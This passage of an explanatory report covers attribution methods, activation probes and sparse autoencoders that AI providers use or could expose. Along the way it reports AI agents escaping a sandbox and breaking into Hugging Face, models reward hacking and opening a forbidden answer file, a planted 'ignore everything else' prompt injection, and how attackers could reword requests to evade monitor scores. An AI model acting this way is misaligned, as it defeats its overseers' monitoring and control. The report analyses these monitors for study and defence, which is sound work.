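The two gradient methods disagree in the same way. The smooth function $F = x_A + x_B - x_A x_B$ matches the values in the example, where each $x$ runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The slope is $1 - x_B$ for A and $1 - x_A$ for B. Both slopes are 0 in the full prompt, so gradient-times-input gives both passages 0. Integrated gradients averages each slope along a path from an empty baseline to the full prompt, with $x_A = x_B = \alpha$. Each slope is then $1 - \alpha$, which averages ½ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, so each passage gets ½.

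| What the score measures | Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of deleting this passage from the full prompt | Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of weakening it slightly | Gradient-times-input | 0 | 0 |
| Average effect of adding it, over all orders | Shapley values | ½ | ½ |
| Accumulated effect as all passages fade in together | Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| Effect of sending it as the only passage | Single-passage test | 1 | 1 |

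These scores are all correct, but the method determines what they can be used for. Leave-one-out shows a customer who wants to shorten the prompt that either passage can be removed, but its zeros would mislead someone trying to find where the 90 days came from. If an API labeled the scores only "importance", customers would have to guess which use they suit.

Attribution methods that agree when two passages state the same fact can disagree when ten do. Shapley values split the credit equally, so each passage stating the notice period gets ½ if there are two and 0.1 if there are ten. Without the LASSO penalty, ContextCite's linear fit compares the average output with and without a passage across random deletions. This also gives ½ each for two copies. With ten, a passage changes the output only when the other nine are all missing, which has a probability of 1 in 512, so each gets about 0.002.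 The penalty would probably reduce that to zero. Companies' files are full of near-duplicates, and each passage gets less credit as more passages state the same fact.

### Aleph Alpha's explanation endpoint

Aleph Alpha is the clearest precedent for attribution as a product feature. Its API's /explain endpoint returns how much the logprobs of a completion would change if the model attended less to each part of the prompt. Customers choose how finely to divide the prompt. According to Scientific American, the company built the underlying method, AtMan, into its own language model in mid-April 2023.

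AtMan changes the model's attention and leaves the prompt intact. In each layer, the attention part computes a score for every earlier position, and a softmax turns these scores into shares that determine how much information the model takes from each. AtMan reruns the model with the scores for one token multiplied by 0.1 in every layer and records how much less likely the answer becomes. (Under the published formula, a negative score moves towards zero, which increases the token's share instead of reducing it.) In one example with the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the completion "fries", suppressing "burgers" has by far the largest effect. The method needs one forward pass per token, or fewer if it treats whole paragraphs as units, and hardly more memory than running the model normally.

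Deiseroth and colleagues compared AtMan with gradient methods on SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts in which people have marked the words that contain each answer. With GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, AtMan had a mean average precision of 73.7, compared with 72.7 for the best gradient method, 51.7 for gradient-times-input and 49.5 for integrated gradients. These scores measure agreement with the human markings, so they are good evidence that AtMan highlights the words a reader would look for. But a model could reach the right answer in some other way, and an attribution that correctly showed this would score lower.

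The researchers also say that suppressing one token at a time would often fail when the input contains redundant information, so they suppress similar tokens together. They measure similarity once, on the token lists that enter the first layer. This helps with images, where neighboring patches of the same panda have similar lists, but "90 days" and "three months" have few similar tokens even though they can mean the same thing in a contract.

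This limitation affects hallucination detection, a use that Aleph Alpha's *Explainability* recommends to customers. In its example, the model answers from general knowledge and the supplied text contributes nothing, which Aleph Alpha takes as a sign that the answer is a hallucination. But a low score shows at most that the answer did not depend on that text, and the answer may still be true. Two passages that support the same answer could also both get low scores, making a well-supported answer look invented. A high score doesn't prove accuracy either, because a model can misread a passage it relies on heavily.

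Another of Aleph Alpha's examples shows why negative scores are useful. The model completes a prompt about a French programmer's favourite food with "pizza". The words "programmer", "favourite" and "food" make this completion more likely, but "French" has the largest effect and makes it less likely. A list of only the positive scores would have omitted the most influential word.

The endpoint's future is uncertain. Aleph Alpha's documentation still listed it in June 2026, but that month's release notes, *PhariaAI v1.260600.0*, deprecate the "luminous worker", the component that runs the company's older Luminous models. The notes don't mention /explain. They describe the software as available on-premise, meaning on customers' own machines. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that the company had already stopped competing to build large language models when it agreed to join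 Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The merger was in its final stages when Cohere closed two other acquisitions, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). Samuel Weinbach, one of AtMan's inventors, will become Cohere's chief research officer once the deal closes, according to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI*.

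A few other companies offer something similar. Geodesia, a small vendor, documents two interfaces in its *Explainability API*, one for attributions from inside its own model and one for black-box attributions. Google Cloud's *Method* reference includes an explain call for endpoints on its AI platform, but the existence of this general method does not show that Gemini supports it.

### Citations from Anthropic and Google

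Many customers already receive something that looks like an attribution. Since January 2025, Anthropic has let customers turn on citations for the documents they send to Claude. The server splits each document into chunks, usually sentences, and the reply includes pointers to the chunks that support each claim, along with the quoted text. In Google's Gemini API, replies grounded in web search can include a list of sources and show which part of the answer goes with which source.

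Both features return pointers alongside the text. According to Anthropic's documentation, the server parses the model's citations and extracts the quoted passages itself, which guarantees that each pointer leads to an existing passage in a document. This is useful because models can invent quotations when asked to quote from memory, but it does not establish that the cited sentence influenced the answer. Google has not documented its source links as readings of activations or gradients either. For some older Gemini models, it returned a confidence score with each link, but the score measured how well the source supported the text.

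Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a citation of this kind corroborative, because it identifies a source that supports a statement. They call an attribution contributive, because it identifies a source that caused the model to make the statement. Suppose a model misreads "the notice period is not 90 days" and answers "90 days". A corroborative method should find no support for this answer, but a contributive method should find the misread sentence, which is the one the customer needs to see. A passage can also support an answer without causing it, as when the model knows the answer from training and cites a passage that happens to agree.

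Wallat, Heuss and colleagues tested for this second case in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2025) and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning the model attached a source to an answer without really relying on it. That figure is a maximum from particular experiments, so it isn't an error rate for Claude or Gemini. A reader can still use an unfaithful citation to check the claim, but a customer can't use it to tell whether the model followed the company's documents or its own prior knowledge.

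ContextCite can do some of this checking. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed Llama-3-8B only the sources with the highest attributions for each of its answers and asked whether those sources supported the answer. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, this distinguished right answers from wrong ones substantially better than showing the model the whole context. Having the model answer again with only the top sources also improved accuracy. They also hid malicious instructions in the context, such as a command to ignore everything else, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. These attacks had succeeded in changing the answer, so the result doesn't show how often ContextCite would raise a false alarm on harmless prompts.

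### Testing whether attributions are right

Nobody has an independent record of what a large model used, so researchers test attributions indirectly. Adebayo and colleagues proposed one of the best-known tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the attributions. An attribution that depends on what the network learned should change completely. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which leave nothing meaningful to learn about the images. Plain gradients passed the checks, but guided backpropagation, a popular method, mostly highlighted the edges in the image and gave nearly the same picture for a trained network and a partly random one.

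Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients had appeared to fail because of how Adebayo and colleagues analyzed the scores. The analysis ignored the sign of the scores and included pixels whose score was zero because of the chosen baseline. After correcting both problems, they found no correlation between the scores for the trained and random networks. Binder and colleagues objected to the test in 2023, showing that meaningless random maps can easily pass it. The test can therefore expose a method that ignores the model, but passing it is weak evidence that a method is right. A provider could run the test on a language model in an afternoon, but a customer can't because it requires changing the weights.

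Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). For sufficiently flexible models, any attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions about the model, such as whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the output. A method is linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of its attributions for each. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

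Two models with one input each, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, show why. With a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1, both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the attribution to be 1 for each. At $x = 1$, however, the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is $3 - 4 = -1$, so a small increase in the input raises $f$ and lowers $g$ even though their attributions are the same.

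Defenders can fairly say that the theorem describes a worst case, since it covers every function a flexible model could represent, and training may produce far better-behaved ones. The theorem also doesn't cover leave-one-out, whose scores need not add up to any particular total (in the contract example, they add up to 0 although the passages together changed the output by 1). Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and testing it directly with repeated calls to the model, which customers can readily do without any internal signal.

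Tests on language models mostly follow this advice by deleting text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures on question-answering and summarization tasks with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The first was the drop in the answer's logprob after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sources. The second was the rank correlation between the effects of random deletions predicted from the scores and the actual effects. ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat every alternative. Averaging the model's attention to each source, which takes much less compute, came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi.

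*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) builds on that mixed result with a method called AT2, which learns in advance how useful each attention head (one of the parallel units within a layer's attention part) tends to be for predicting the effect of deleting text. AT2 can then score a new answer from attention weights that the model has already computed, whereas ContextCite has to fit a new formula for every answer. The paper reports that AT2 is about as accurate as methods that need many deletions. It would take little enough computation for a provider to return attributions with ordinary replies. Customers can't run AT2 on a closed model because no API gives them attention weights.

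These tests are arguably circular, since they use deletion to grade methods fitted to deletion. The circularity matters if someone presents the scores as a description of the model's reasoning. It matters much less if the customer only wants to predict what would happen without certain passages, because the tests measure that. Attributions to the input also leave out the steps between a passage and the answer. Researchers try to trace those steps with graphs linking features inside the model.

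### Explaining a decision to the person affected

A company that uses a language model to assess loan or job applications may have to explain a decision to the applicant. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment and in judging creditworthiness, and the Act's rules for them take effect in stages. If asked, the deployer, here the API customer rather than the model's provider, must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

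A list of attributions would meet only part of that requirement, because it can't show what the company's staff did with the model's output or which rules the company applied afterwards. A high score for a bank statement also doesn't show the applicant what in the statement counted against them.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a related right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The court held that the company must explain intelligibly how it actually used the person's data to reach the result, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it could be enough to tell the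 person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

This suggestion favors changing the input over scoring it. A lender could raise the income in an application from €2,000 to €2,400 a month, send each version to the model 100 times, and report that refusals fell from 80 to 30. An applicant can understand that, and the lender needs no access to the model's internals. The lender needs to change the income everywhere it appears, because a form that contradicts the attached payslip might lead to a refusal for a different reason. It also needs a record of the model version and prompt used for the original decision, so that it tests the same system.

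A US lender that denies credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, either in the notice of denial or on request. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Leave-one-out could produce a false notice. If missed payments appear in both the credit report and the bank statements, deleting either document alone may not change the result, so both would score zero and the notice would omit the real reason for the denial. Shapley values would split the missed payments' score between the two documents, possibly ranking each below a less important factor that appears only once. To avoid this, the lender would have to decide how to group the facts before seeing any scores, so that it could treat the missed payments as a single factor and remove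 every mention of them at once.

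## Probe scores and alerts

A provider can train a probe to detect something as specific as a coding agent cheating on a test or a user planning a cyberattack. A company can't determine either from logprobs or attributions. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all run probes on their own models.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest and most common probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation $a$ by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

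$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe had weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The probe's logit is the total, 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the score is 0.57. A probe on one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 works the same way with 8,192 weights.

The weights come from examples with known answers. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual starting point. A developer takes a labeled set of texts, runs them through the model, collects the activations at one layer and fits a logistic regression to them. If an example has the label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and the probe gives it a score of $p$, each training step changes the weights in proportion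 to

$$(y - p)\,a.$$

If the three-number activation came from a harmful text, $y - p$ is 0.43. A step of size 0.1 moves the weights towards the activation and raises the score from 0.57 to 0.64. If the text was harmless, the step moves the weights away from the activation and lowers the score.

The labels determine what the probe detects. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. People who defend computer systems use much the same vocabulary as people who attack them, so the training data included "hard negatives", harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Without them, a probe could learn to detect the topic of computer security and still score well in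 tests against ordinary chat.

Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the server has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reading every layer of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. It estimates that running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a checker takes about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

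### Pooling token scores over a long session

A linear probe gives each token a score, but a provider usually has to make one decision about a whole prompt or conversation. Averaging the logits works well enough for short texts. Now suppose that a prompt of 100,000 tokens contains a 50-token request for malware, and that the logit is 4 on those 50 tokens and −2 everywhere else. The average is

$$\frac{50 \times 4 - 99{,}950 \times 2}{100{,}000} = -1.997,$$

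which is almost exactly what a harmless prompt would get.

Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the request but creates more false alarms. If every token has a one-in-a-million chance of a false spike, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one. For a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the average length of the harmless long prompts in Google's tests, the chance is 59%. Smoothing helps by removing isolated spikes. One common version keeps a running average,

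$$m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1},$$

where $z_t$ is the logit at token $t$, and uses the highest value that $m$ reaches. Kramár and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so each new token counts for half.

An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight and computes a weighted average. This can still dilute the signal. If each token of the malware request had 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request would make up less than 5% of the total weight in the 100,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues got better results by taking the weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and keeping the highest one. Their tests show how much depends on this choice:

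| Detector | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long coding prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, best 10-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
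| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a checker | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The researchers trained all these probes on short prompts. An attention probe also trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory.

The windowed probe still did badly on attacks it had little preparation for. It missed 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, twice the share Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of their probe outperformed all the language models, but in their own results table that variant has a higher weighted error (2.50%) than Flash (2.04%) or Pro (2.21%). The table does show that a probe can come close to a large model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, which is nearly as useful to a provider.

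The weighting in that error also reflects Google's priorities. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. This makes sense for a company with a huge volume of harmless traffic. A bank whose agent can make payments might accept many more false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

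Google's researchers studied only prompts, but Anthropic's probe also has to score an answer as the model writes it, which makes the labels harder to use. People or models label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If two training examples share the same opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

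Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving each token a different weight in the training loss. They first average the logits over the latest 16 tokens and then weight each position in proportion to

$$e^{\bar z_t/\tau},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed logit and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 1. A position with a smoothed logit of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with −4. The probe can therefore give the innocent opening a low score at almost no cost, even in an exchange that ends badly. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a great deal, as it should, because a single alarm can cut off the rest of the reply.

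The smoothing also protects against isolated spikes. If one token in the window has a logit of 10 and the other 15 have −3, the average is about −2.2 and the probe does not trigger. In deployment, Anthropic uses a running average instead of the 16-token window because it requires the server to store only one number between tokens.

### Passing suspicious cases to a larger model

A cheap probe doesn't have to make the final decision. In a cascade, it clears the cases that look harmless and passes the rest to a slower and more accurate checker. Google's version uses two thresholds:

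$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the larger model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the probe's score. With Flash as the larger model and about 8% of prompts passed on, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars were wide enough that most of the settings they tried overlap.

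Anthropic's production system has one threshold for escalation, and the probe keeps a vote afterwards. The second stage is a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the final logit is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the result is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, so a strongly negative classifier score can narrowly outweigh a positive probe score. Combining the two works because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested both on about 7,000 exchanges from people Anthropic had engaged to attack its models. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding, and the pair did better than either alone. The researchers chose the best mix for each pair on the test data itself, which somewhat inflates the result, though equal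 weights did nearly as well. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which would matter to a laboratory or a university.

Cunningham and colleagues then ran the full system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which is a trial alongside the existing service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. The checks used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

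Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% it had published for an earlier system, but the paper's table also lists two intermediate designs with lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%. The evidence for the security ranking is also limited. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the cascade without a probe and 0.019 for the previous generation. Because the rate is based on a single vulnerability, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028, which includes the rates for both older systems.

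### What the labs see and what customers see

OpenAI also uses probes, mainly to monitor its own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system whose first layer is activation probes, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent and, eventually, people. The system covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of the coding agent Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

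OpenAI replayed the records of the July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured server, the system flagged it within 15 minutes. These times are for all the system's layers together, so they don't show how much the probes contributed. The replay is also an easier test than an unknown attack, because OpenAI knew what had happened.

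Customers of these companies see refusals but no other sign of the monitoring. At the rates in Anthropic's trial, about 5,450 of every 100,000 exchanges would be checked a second time and then continue normally, with no sign of the check in the reply. When a classifier stops an answer, the notice from Anthropic or OpenAI contains no score. OpenAI's internal monitoring sends alerts to the company's own responders. Google has deployed its probes in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues describe a high score as triggering some mitigation in place of the normal reply.

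Providers have an obvious reason to hide a misuse score, since an attacker who could see it could reword a request until the score fell. That reason is much weaker for a probe that detects personal data or invented names, because the customer usually wants to catch these too.

### Goodfire's monitors for open models

Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, has the clearest commercial offer. In October 2026, it released monitors for open-weight models hosted by Baseten, which runs models for other businesses. Companies that host open-weight models have the activations on their own servers, so they don't need the original developer to release anything. Customers of GPT-6 or Claude can't add a third party's probe in this way.

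Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) had described the research behind one kind of monitor a few weeks earlier. Reward hacking means earning the training reward through a shortcut, such as reading the answer key, without doing the task. Goodfire ran three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three sets of agent tasks and counted reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts. Those figures depend on a broad definition of reward hacking. Goodfire's examples include copying a memorised solution, which most people would call cheating. They also include recognising that the task is an evaluation and reasoning about its hidden tests, which a model might do and still solve the problem honestly.

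The researchers found the signal with a method even simpler than logistic regression. They wrote short synthetic code examples with and without reward hacking, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space, and a new activation's score is how far it extends in that direction. To see what the direction tracked, they searched ordinary internet text for the passages that scored highest. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test without being fast in normal use, and another described a machine learning system that hid information in its images to retrieve later. Neither passage is code from an agent's task, which is fairly good evidence that the direction represents something more general than a quirk of the training examples.

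The evidence supports the claim that activations during reward hacking differ in a way that also appears in texts about cheating. Goodfire goes further and says that models "know" when they are reward hacking. It also says that its probes catch cases that a language model misses when reading the working text, and that they work well beyond their training data. Goodfire sells the probes and ran these tests itself, so independent results on a customer's kind of traffic would be much more useful.

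Two sets of figures circulate for the Baseten monitors. In one, they catch 93% of bad sessions and raise false alarms on 5.5% of good ones. In the other, the rates are 94% and 8.7%. The figures could come from two settings of the same monitor, because lowering a single probe's threshold never reduces the number of bad sessions caught or false alarms raised. They could equally come from two versions of the monitor or two sets of test sessions. Among 100,000 sessions of which 100 are bad, moving from the first pair of rates to the second would catch one more bad session but raise about 3,200 more false alarms.

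### Why most alerts can be false

The share of alerts that are true depends on how common bad sessions are as well as on the probe. If a fraction $r$ of sessions are bad, the probe catches a fraction $h$ of them, and it raises a false alarm on a fraction $f$ of the good ones, then

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{r\,h}{r\,h + (1-r)\,f}.$$

If one session in 1,000 is bad, then 100,000 sessions include 100 bad ones. A monitor that catches 93% of bad sessions and flags 5.5% of good ones would catch 93 of the bad sessions, but also flag about 5,495 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 93 of the roughly 5,588 alerts, or 1.7%, would be correct. With rates of 94% and 8.7%, the share falls to 1.1%.

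| Bad sessions | Alerts per 100,000 sessions | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,588 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 6,375 | 14.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 14,250 | 65.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 49,250 | 94.4% |

The same monitor could therefore work very well for a developer whose models cheat in half their training tasks, but exhaust the staff of a company whose agents rarely misbehave with false alarms to review. If one session in 1,000 is bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.5% to about 0.09%, with no loss in the catch rate, for half the alerts to be true.

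A second checker can achieve much of this. Suppose a larger model reviews the 5,588 flagged sessions, confirms 90% of the bad ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the good ones. About 84 true alerts and 55 false ones remain, so 60% are true, and the larger model has reviewed fewer than 6% of all sessions. This calculation assumes that the larger model's errors are independent of the probe's. Anthropic found that probes and separate classifiers make fairly different mistakes, which makes the assumption more plausible, but the errors will overlap somewhat.

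Buyers also need to know whether a false-alarm rate is per turn or per session, and how long the tested sessions were. If a monitor wrongly flags 5.5% of turns, and its errors are independent, a harmless session of 20 turns has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm. A rate measured on short sessions can be just as misleading for agents that work for hours, as Google's test results for long prompts show.

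### Invented names, personal data and doubtful answers

Probes can also warn about mistakes, which are far more common than attacks. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso et al., 2025) uses them to flag invented names as the model writes them. Such a probe needs labels for individual words, since one answer may contain nine real court cases and one invented one. Software that receives the scores could underline a doubtful name for the reader or look it up before showing it. Logprobs are a poor substitute because they can be low for a real but rare name and high for an invented one that sounds right.

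Goodfire has gone further and used a hallucination probe to change the model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, its researchers Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath discuss using the probe to steer the model while it runs and to provide reward in further training. In November 2026, the company reported a similar experiment on cheating, which Booth describes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. The researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training taught the models to open it almost every time, so the researchers used a probe to penalise doing so. They have tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

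Training on a probe's score may make the score less useful as a warning. A model can lower it by inventing fewer names, or by representing invented names in a way the probe no longer detects. Balsam and McGrath acknowledge this concern. A provider that trains a model this way would need other evidence, such as a hand-checked sample of names, before telling customers that a low score still means what it used to. Even without such training, a probe may stop working after a model update, because it is fitted to one model's activations.

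Finding personal data is a simpler task. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personally identifiable information, such as names and addresses, for the AI agents of the Japanese internet company Rakuten. These probes read SAE features instead of raw activations. Goodfire reports that they did about as well as a language model used as a judge, cost far less, and generalized from synthetic training examples to real data much better than other probes. This generalization is especially useful here because a company protecting its users' data would rather not collect thousands of real examples to train a detector.

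The other everyday use is sending doubtful answers to a person. If checking an answer costs €2 and letting a mistake through costs €50, the check pays whenever the chance of a mistake is above 4%. A raw probe score usually isn't that chance. Developers often train on about as many bad examples as good ones, and the score then reflects a world in which half of all answers are wrong. If the real share is $r$, and the two kinds of answer otherwise look as they did in training, the corrected logit is

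$$z' = z + \ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

Suppose 2% of a company's answers are wrong. A score of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, which the correction lowers to −0.95, so the real chance of a mistake is about 28%. The 4% cutoff corresponds to a raw score of 0.67. If a mistake cost only €5, the cutoff would rise to a 40% chance of a mistake, or a raw score of 0.97. The customer can calculate these probabilities and cutoffs from a score and a few hundred checked answers, but not from an alert.

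## Feature activations and steering

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) measures a dictionary of features at once and can be trained without labeled examples. Each feature is also a direction in the model's activations, so whoever runs the model can strengthen or weaken the feature to change the answer. Since 2024, several companies have sold or previewed this kind of access, mostly for open-weight models. However, SAEs have done worse in controlled tests than in demonstrations.

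### How an SAE splits up an activation

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The first half of the network, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for every feature $i$ in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

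$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation itself. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss as small as possible on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on using features, which keeps most of them at zero. This term includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

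Suppose activations had only two numbers and the dictionary had three features: "bridges" with the direction (1, 0), "San Francisco" with (0, 1) and "Golden Gate Bridge" with (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could be 3 units of "bridges" plus 4 of "San Francisco", or 5 units of "Golden Gate Bridge". Both combinations rebuild the activation exactly, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ for the pair and $5\lambda$ for the single feature, so training favours the single, more specific feature.

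The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. If the SAE uses $f$ units of "Golden Gate Bridge" and nothing else, the loss is $(5-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 5 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the best strength is 4.5 rather than 5. An encoder with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a constant of −0.5 produces this value: 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all on the model's middle layer. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Up to 35% of the variation therefore had no corresponding feature, and so no label. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working features.

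### Writing and testing labels

The training loss doesn't refer to human concepts, so features have to be labeled after training, and there are far too many for people to label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. The model then uses only that description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

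Anthropic's researchers also tested labels by having a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of a feature from 0, for text to which the label was irrelevant, to 3, for text that the feature cleanly identified. Templeton and colleagues report that nearly all the strongest activations of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to other monuments and tourist attractions. They chose the features for this test because their meanings were straightforward, so the results don't show how good an average label is.

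The ratings measure a feature's specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Customers also need to know its sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 customer emails threaten legal action, and a feature labelled "threats of legal action" is active on 40 of those 100 and on no other emails. The feature would get a perfect rating for specificity but miss 60% of the threats.

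Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's main experiments using Llama 3.1 8B and publicly available SAEs. They extracted features and steered with them, but had difficulty distinguishing features on similar themes. This is a practical problem for a customer who searches a dictionary for "complaints" and gets a dozen results with nearly the same label. A second SAE trained on the same model may also divide the theme into different features.

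### What an API reply could contain

No standard format exists for feature readings. A reply might attach something like this invented example to the token "Canberra":

```json
{
  "token": "Canberra",
  "dictionary": "layer-40-v3",
  "share_explained": 0.71,
  "features": [
    {"id": 48213, "label": "capital cities", "strength": 7.9, "max_seen": 9.6},
    {"id": 90277, "label": "Australia", "strength": 6.1, "max_seen": 11.2},
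    {"id": 3310, "label": "quiz questions", "strength": 0.8, "max_seen": 8.4}
  ]
}
```

Customers need the highest value seen for each feature to interpret the strengths. "Capital cities" is at 82% of its maximum and "Australia" at 54%. "Quiz questions" is at 10%, and Templeton and colleagues' results suggest that the label may no longer fit at that level. Customers can use the share explained to see how much of the activation the dictionary leaves out. They also need the identifier because a provider may rewrite a label without changing the feature.

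With 300 active features per token and about 75 bytes per entry, a full list in this format would add more than 20 MB to a 1,000-token answer. A provider would more likely return only the strongest few features for each token, as APIs do with logprobs, or the strongest over the whole conversation.

### Steering as addition

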